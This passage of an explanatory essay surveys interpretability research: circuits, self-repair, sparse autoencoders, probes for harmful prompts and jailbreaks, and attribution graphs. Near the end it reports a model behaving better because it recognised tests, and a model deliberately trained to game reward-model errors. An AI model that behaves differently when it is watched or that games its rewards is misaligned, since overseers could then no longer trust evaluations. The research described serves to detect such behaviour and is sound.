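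Wang and colleagues also used their knowledge of the circuit's parts to make a modest prediction about the model's behavior. Because the circuit detects the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes these longer passages.

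### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three name movers at once, but the right name's lead fell by only 5% because other heads began copying "Mary" instead. The researchers suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

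Dropout isn't necessary for this kind of compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a model with 7 billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as statements about which sport someone played. A later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

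Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed this *self-repair* in several families of models when they removed single heads and ran the models on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Self-repair makes ablation hard to interpret. If removing a head changes little, the head may be unimportant, or it may be important but other components compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda think this is usually manageable, because circuit researchers mainly need to know whether a head matters at all, and a few heads matter far more than the rest. Researchers could still misclassify heads of middling importance.

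### Redundancy as a mechanism

Zou and colleagues cite networks' robustness to losing whole layers as evidence against circuits. It is good evidence against a diagram in which each part has one job and nothing can replace it, but a network can also be robust because of mechanisms that researchers can describe.

One reason is that the transformer's residual stream is a running sum, so removing a layer takes out one term and leaves a path for everything else. McGrath and colleagues mention earlier work on image classifiers with a similar design, which found that these networks behave like a collection of shallower networks and that their layers often don't depend on one another.

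Self-repair also has an arithmetic cause. Before the model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, and one head contributes 0.5 of that. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If the removal also shrinks the stream slightly, the model divides by a smaller number, and all the scores grow by, say, 2%. The right token's score is then 14.79, so it has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect.

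The negative name movers also contribute to self-repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", early layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This account explains 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the score of "Mary" and the negative heads lower it somewhat. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have little to suppress, so the model's performance drops less than expected. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

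Researchers have therefore explained much of the redundancy in terms of components, though not all of it, and Zou and colleagues' inference from robustness seems too strong. To account for the rest, Rushing and Nanda speculate that many layers successively improve a running guess, so a later head can do a job that an earlier one left undone. As evidence, they note that backup heads start copying names when given the input that the name movers normally get. However, heads that do some basic jobs, including induction heads, don't seem to have substitutes.

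### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% faithfulness figure depends partly on how Wang and colleagues measured it. They described a circuit made of particular connections but tested it by replacing the whole output of each head outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) made small changes to this test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. When they replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Scores fell when they ignored the word positions at which each head in the circuit is supposed to work.

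The score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose that in the full model the right name leads by 4 on one sentence and by 1 on another, and that in the circuit it leads by 3 and 2. Both averages are 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit too. They also found that the circuit's score varied widely between sentences, so the average can be good even when the circuit and the model differ on many sentences.

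Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations remove different information. Setting a component's output to zero removes all the information it carries, including that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the heads that compute this. Replacing the output with its average on similar sentences keeps that information and removes only which name it is. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers say which ablation they used, and comparing scores from different studies can be misleading.

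### Different circuits with the same score

Quite different explanations can also pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and several interpretations could fit a single circuit. More than one algorithm also passed tests of causal abstraction.

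Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, similarly found that largely different circuits in GPT-2 can do the indirect-object task. They used a program to search for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model. Both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

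Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, and that circuit research finds them one at a time. One of their results casts some doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy on a choice between two names fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit worked independently in the full model, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when nearly everything else is inactive.

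Their smallest circuit is another reason for caution, because a set of connections that can do a task on its own is not necessarily how the model does the task. The circuit has just three connections: from the input to the first layer of neurons, from there to one attention head, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. The head appears to be the one McDougall and colleagues studied, which works against the right answer in the full model. The circuit lacks the connections that determine where this head attends, so the head should attend to all the words equally and suppress a repeated name more than a name that appears once. That would be enough to choose "Mary", but it's a different method from the one Wang and colleagues found.

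Circuits that pass a stricter test overlap more. With another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Several circuits pass partly because the tests are too easy, though more than one circuit passed even the stricter test.

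### Multiple choice in a model 600 times larger

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They studied how it produces the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla got 68% right on a broad test of knowledge, while versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights did about as well as guessing, so they could not have found a circuit for this skill in the smaller versions.

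Lieberum and colleagues recovered almost all of the model's performance by copying the activity of 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, from one question to another. Some of these heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. These components are only the last stage of the process, and the researchers did not study how the model computes which answer is correct.

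Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to say what information the heads use. On ordinary questions, the heads seemed to pick out an item by its position in the list, such as the third. If that were the whole explanation, the heads should work the same way whatever the labels are. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. Anderson's argument would lead one to expect this kind of failure, in which an account of the parts fits familiar cases but does not fully carry over to new ones.

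### Training a network to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI responded to such difficulties by changing the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections and a concept cannot easily be spread across many parts of the network.

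They then tested the models on 20 simple choices between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each choice, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still choose well with the rest of the model fixed at its average activity. The parts of these circuits were individual neurons, residual stream channels and channels inside attention heads, which are much finer than the parts of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

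One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one.

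A person can follow every number in this circuit, which nobody can do for the 26 heads in GPT-2. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

A second circuit led to a better prediction. In Python, a list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets. To choose between one and two, the model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would wrongly use a single bracket at the end of a long nested list, and it did. It also wrongly used two brackets to close a simple list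 when they put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before it. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

For a few simple behaviours, researchers rebuilt the whole from its parts, both by substitution and by prediction. They did it partly by choosing a whole that would be easy to rebuild, somewhat as the engineers of the 6502 built their chip from units they already understood. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits they studied by hand because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some of the parts still had other uses elsewhere in the model.

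### The price of sparsity and the way back to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Modern chips multiply full tables of numbers quickly but handle scattered nonzero entries badly. Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable models, and they struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits easier to read but reduces its ability, while making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both.

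To explain an ordinary model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with *bridges* that translate each model's activity into the other's at every layer. The training rewarded combinations that run the early layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other. The researchers then changed a readable channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the two models share some representations, but not that they have the same circuits.

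Other researchers try to simplify the weights of an existing model instead of training a new one. Gao and colleagues mention two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, that write a network's weights as a sum of simple components. The aim is for only a few components to matter on any one input, so a researcher can ignore the rest. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also belongs to this line of work. If these methods succeed, they would avoid the main weakness of sparse training, because they would explain the model people actually use.

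*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role when examined one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. Researchers found each of the 2025 circuits by starting from a task they had chosen, whereas reading individual weights could reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test.

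### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

Leo Gao, the 2025 work's first author, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao argues that some important possibilities, such as whether a model is honest or scheming against its developers, are hard to tell apart from outside, and that examining the mechanism could distinguish them much faster than many indirect experiments. Gao also expects methods to last longer if people know why they work, since future AI systems may be very different from current ones. As evidence of progress, Gao compares the two dozen heads of the indirect-object circuit with the half-dozen neurons and attention channels that now explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao concedes that the newer circuits come from models built to be readable.

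Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. One demanding test, causal scrubbing, requires that any part outside the circuit can be replaced with its activity from any other text, not just with an average, without harming performance. Two values that supposedly mean the same thing must also be interchangeable. The sparse circuits do not fully pass. Gao sees this as a reason to keep working, because a field can measure its progress against tests that no method has passed yet.

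Another researcher objected that no human could hold all the detail of an advanced model in mind. Taking one question at a time would not fully solve this, because to be certain of even one answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that might overturn it. The completeness test on GPT-2 shows the problem on a small scale. The circuit looked complete until Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would make it fail the test.

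The critic had once hoped that people could settle for good but imperfect arguments, but became less optimistic, partly because of self-repair and negative heads. The critic added that accepting imperfect arguments means no longer aiming for full understanding, and is close to the "pragmatic" interpretability that Google DeepMind's team has adopted. The critic seems right about guarantees for large models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Gao's next target is more modest. It is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and recurring patterns in that version might help researchers understand GPT-2. The critic also wants most of this research to continue, and mainly disputes Gao's goal for it.

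## Sparse autoencoders put in place of a model's activations

OpenAI's sparse models are easy to read because researchers trained them to be. For models already in use, researchers have mostly relied on sparse autoencoders to find the parts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites the activity at one place in a language model as a sum of a few features picked from a long list called a dictionary.

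### How the dictionary works

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an earlier OpenAI project, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Let $x$ be the list of numbers in the residual stream at one position. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of $k$ directions, each multiplied by its score, plus a vector $b$ that is the same for every input. Training adjusts the two matrices and $b$ to minimize the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

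Older designs let the number of active features vary and minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes the autoencoder use fewer features. This penalty has the side effect of making every active feature too weak. The autoencoders that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 3 models, penalise the number of active features instead.

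These features are a partial answer to the complaint that bottom-up work cannot get beyond the level of neurons. Each feature is a pattern across a whole population of neurons, the kind of unit Zou and colleagues recommend, but no researcher chose the concept beforehand, because the autoencoder receives only the model's activations on ordinary text. Afterwards a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature and works out what they have in common.

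Some features are quite abstract. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One responded to mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelt variable name or a division by zero, in several programming languages, but not to misspelt words in ordinary English. When the researchers strengthened this feature while the model was reading correct code, the model predicted an error message.

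### Replacing the activity and measuring the damage

The substitution test for an autoencoder is simple. Researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the damage as a share of what happens when they set the activity to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

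By this measure the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues put that figure in a footnote, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor substitute scores well. Suppose the loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the residual stream is zeroed. A score of 98.2% then means that the loss with the dictionary is 2.18, and that the model typically gives the right token about 16% less probability than it normally would.

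They preferred to measure the effect by how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts as badly as GPT-4 does when a sum of features replaces the activity at a single layer. It would take 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

There seems to be no newer estimate in terms of training compute. Setting the activations to zero is still a common baseline, and Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used it in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, autoencoders trained on 25 million tokens generally preserved the model's predictions almost as well as ones trained on 500 million.

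Better training reduces the damage. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained autoencoders to match the model's predictions as well as its activations during the last few percent of training, which cut the extra loss by 20% to 50%. Several kinds of fine-tuning gave about the same gain, and combining them added little, so Karvonen suspects that they all correct the same error. Results were mixed on tests of how useful the features are.

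Another common measure is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder reproduces. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) identify a serious flaw in this measure. Many models produce a few enormous activations, which put most of the variation into one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction holds about 99.89% of it. Their autoencoders for this model got that direction right and missed a third of everything else, but still scored 99.96%, because a third of 0.11% is only about 0.04%. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, substitution did up to 44% less damage with the same number of active features.

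Even a perfect score would not show that anyone understands the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary, with an entry for every possible state, could reproduce the activations exactly with one active feature at a time. Such a dictionary would be useless as an explanation.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction error is the difference $x - \hat{x}$, and larger dictionaries remove part of it. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for GPT-4. With 128 features active at a time, it puts the unexplained share of the variation for a dictionary of $n$ features at about

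$$2.14\,n^{-0.221} + 0.177.$$

| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| 131,000 | 34% |
| 1 million | 28% |
| 17 million | 23% |
| No limit | 18% |

If the trend continues, no dictionary would remove the last 18%. Doubling the number of active features lowers this floor by only about 6% of its value. Gao and colleagues were surprised to find any floor, and they suggest that the activity may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

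Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined these errors in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. With a linear formula, they could predict about half of the error from the original activations, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably contains features that the dictionary has not learned yet. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size regardless of dictionary size.

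Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. They also tried a more powerful way of choosing which features to activate, which reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

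Both parts harm the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, which is evidence against the persistent part being noise that the model ignores. In the small network that adds modulo 113, by contrast, discarding noise improved the loss slightly. But the persistent part could still consist largely of mistakes that the autoencoder adds, since those would harm predictions too. Nobody has yet separated these mistakes from the information that the autoencoder fails to capture.

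### Splitting and absorption

The features depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a code that writes data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it became three features: one mainly for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. All three describe something real, but the number of base64 features in the model can only be given for a particular dictionary size.

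*Feature absorption* is a worse problem, because it makes a feature's label wrong. Suppose a model stores two facts about the word "snake", that it means a snake and that it starts with S, along perpendicular directions $a$ and $s$. An honest dictionary would activate two features at strength 1:

$$x = 1\cdot a + 1\cdot s.$$

The autoencoder can save a feature by learning the combined direction $(a+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and activating it alone, at strength $\sqrt{2}$:

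$$x = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{a+s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The reconstruction is equally good, but it uses one active feature instead of two, with a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2. Either kind of penalty is therefore lower after the change. The "starts with S" feature still activates on "sun" and "salt" but not on "snake", an exception that someone relying on its label would not expect. A monitor for deception could miss cases in the same way.

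He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* that, for the attention layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a dictionary of 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000. They suspect that splitting and absorption explain this odd result. Matryoshka training, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, helps reduce absorption, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

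Two autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), whose work Delisle and Tan build on, trained two autoencoders on Llama-3-8B with the same data but different random starting values, and found that only about 30% of features recurred. In five of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, the most important features were less stable than features chosen at random. Of the 50 most important, 43 to 48 had no match in another run, while a random 50 would have included 19 to 27 without a match.

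Much of this instability comes from the same dominant direction that inflates the scores, since an autoencoder can build it from many different combinations of features. After Delisle and Tan removed the direction, at least 73% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but only 44% to 68% did across the whole dictionary. Training on more data also reduces the instability. Ghosh and colleagues compared small training runs on Gemma-2-2B with a run on 500 million tokens. By a strict standard, 2% of the features matched those from the larger run after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although 5 million tokens were already enough to recover the model's predictions well.

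It seems unlikely that these methods find the one right set of parts, though they may still find the right region. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whom both of these groups cite, report that features which fail to recur mostly cover the same spaces from one run to the next. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west. This variation between runs would not trouble Williams and colleagues, who judge a division into parts by its usefulness, but it matters to someone who wants to identify a particular feature as the model's concept of deception.

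### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders are useful. They reasoned that if an autoencoder finds the concepts a model really uses, a detector made from a few of its features should not depend on accidental patterns and should keep working on unfamiliar prompts.

The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to a 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 chat model. Some prompts included a *jailbreak*, text designed to get around the model's refusals. Others were harmless requests made to look harmful, such as asking the model only to count the words in a harmful text. The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training prompts.

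The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the residual stream at one layer and learns the weights from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not properly sort even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

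They also trained linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the real activations. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra training on chat data. The reconstruction error therefore contains information about harmful intent that matters most on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why the features did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed or distorted the ones that matter. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on many datasets. They also found no consistent advantage for features, even under difficult conditions, according to their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. The DeepMind team decided to prioritize research on sparse autoencoders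 less and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

This is some of the best evidence for the critics' premise that top-down methods work without an account of the parts. A linear probe starts from a concept, takes little compute to train, and outperformed a tool that had taken up much of the field's effort. The comparison was not entirely fair to the autoencoder, however. The team had learned from its features that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The researchers then cleaned the data, which probably helped the probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using an autoencoder.

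### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025 the DeepMind team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team gives two reasons. The first is disappointment, because the error of sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away", self-repair makes experiments harder to interpret, and models designed to be readable don't seem to be getting cheap enough for the most capable systems. The second is that models now do things worth investigating directly, such as detecting that they are being tested.

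Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction that represents this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Leo Gao's defence of full understanding is the natural reply, since a method that succeeds on a stand-in task may stop working on the next generation of models if nobody knows why it worked. The DeepMind team acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real deception, because it catches a model only when the model openly plans to lie. The 8% figure has a related weakness. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, so it takes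 more work to show that the model now behaves as it would outside a test.

Another objection is to the team's demand that research produce useful results within about ten years, with ambitious work judged by its results on practical tasks. A strict rule like this could have ended the search for an explanation of superconductivity too early. But quantum mechanics was already producing other useful results, which is roughly the evidence the team asks for. The team also says it can't rule out that the ambitious approach will succeed, and it argues only about what an additional researcher should work on. Its position is therefore close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion about money and people, and little in the evidence so far refutes it.

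### When nobody knows what to look for

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have the concept in mind. Sparse autoencoders have done best at finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The DeepMind team still calls them powerful for this, and mentions the finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, which few people would have thought to collect examples of.

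In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise to test such discovery. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models used in training, even where those scores are mistaken. For example, the model had learned from documents that reward models favour chocolate in recipes, so it added chocolate to dishes where it does not belong. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

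The exercise is good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps. It is weaker evidence for autoencoders in particular, because the successful teams could also search the training documents that gave the model its objective. Still, a top-down search would have been hard to start, because nobody would collect examples of a model aiming for high scores from faulty reward models without already suspecting that aim.

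Developers also use features to trace faults. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, investigated a model that switched to Chinese while answering in English. They ranked the features by activity and found one for Chinese text near the top. Suppressing that feature stopped the switching. The cause was easy to guess, but the team also used such features in training to discourage language-mixing and endless repetition.

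### Flawed parts, a missing level or an incomplete list

Autoencoders can thus be useful while failing the substitution test. How much the failure counts against bottom-up interpretability depends on its cause.

An incomplete dictionary is certainly one cause of the damage. The unexplained share of the activations falls as dictionaries grow, and the predictable half of the error behaves as if it contains features the dictionary has not yet learned. Flawed parts are another cause. Karvonen's fine-tuning and Delisle and Tan's correction both reduced the damage without adding features, so some of it came from how researchers had trained the autoencoder. Absorption is also a flaw, but it can leave the reconstruction, and therefore the test score, unchanged.

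It would help Anderson's followers most if a list of separate features omitted a level of organisation. Such a list breaks up the curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, for example, and the part of the error that does not shrink might contain more structure of this kind. This is a guess so far, because nobody has described that part of the error in other terms and shown that the description restores the model's performance. Researchers have also begun to use tools called transcoders, which replace what a layer computes rather than its activity at one moment.

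Anderson's argument is about people who already know the parts. These researchers had no good list of parts larger than neurons, so they were closer to the worm biologists, whose wiring diagram was incomplete. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions was equivalent to losing nine tenths of the model's training compute. This is strong evidence against that dictionary, but much weaker evidence that no better set of parts exists.

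## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, reached particular answers. For each prompt they drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram showing which features were active and how strongly each affected the others. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to tasks ranging from geography questions to rhyming poems.

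### Imitating what the neurons compute

A transcoder learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, using features of which only a few are active at a time. It therefore approximates what the layer does, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes activity without showing how the next layer transforms it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had used transcoders to find circuits one layer at a time.

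Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If $a^k$ lists the activity of the features that read at layer $k$, the transcoder's version of the neurons' output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}.$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The team also trained a transcoder with 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model.

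The cross-layer design makes the graphs much shorter. Language models often write the same information to the residual stream in layer after layer, perhaps because later contributions are larger and would otherwise outweigh it. When the 18-layer model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features that read at the first layer.

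### A copy of the model for one prompt

Putting the transcoder in the place of all the neurons gives a *replacement model*, which still uses the original attention heads. Its mistakes accumulate, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later one. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*, with three changes:

1. They record how much each attention head drew from each position when the original model read the prompt, and keep those amounts fixed.
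2. They also fix the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream.
3. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the neurons' real output and the transcoder's.

The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that each feature's input has to exceed before the feature becomes active. The effect of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product,

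$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection, added up over every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. These products are the edges of the graph, and the edges that lead into a feature add up to its total input.

Suppose a feature that favours the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1. A Texas feature with activity 2 connects to it with a weight of 0.3, and a capital-naming feature with activity 1.5 connects to it with a weight of 0.4, so each contributes 0.6. If errors contribute another 0.2, the total is 1.4 and the Austin feature is active. Without the Texas feature, the total would be 0.8, so the graph predicts that the Austin feature would switch off.

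The graph also has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the likely next tokens and the errors. An error node affects other nodes but has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there.

### From millions of edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, a program calculates each node's influence on the answer along all paths and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

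People then label the remaining features and group those with the same role into *supernodes*. For example, in a prompt about the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. They belong together because only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could make all the groupings they needed.

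The graph describes the copy, and Haiku might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the activity of a supernode in Haiku itself and checked whether other features and the answer changed as the graph predicted. Some agreement is nearly guaranteed. If a graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, the direct effect of A on B follows from fixed weights, so the real test is whether C and the answer change as predicted. They guarded against one kind of bias by choosing their labels and groups before they measured the effects.

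### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first identifying the state, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital. These two paths meet at features that favour saying "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin".

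The interventions largely confirmed the two-step path. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital instead, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

The researchers then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They took the features that represent California from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas features. Haiku answered "Sacramento". The method resembles the interchange interventions on networks that add three numbers, and the result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some needed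 a stronger intervention.

The evidence is weaker because the interventions had to be strong. Setting features to zero often changed too little, so the researchers had to set them to negative values. To introduce a feature, they often had to make it much more active than it normally gets. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

### A planned rhyme

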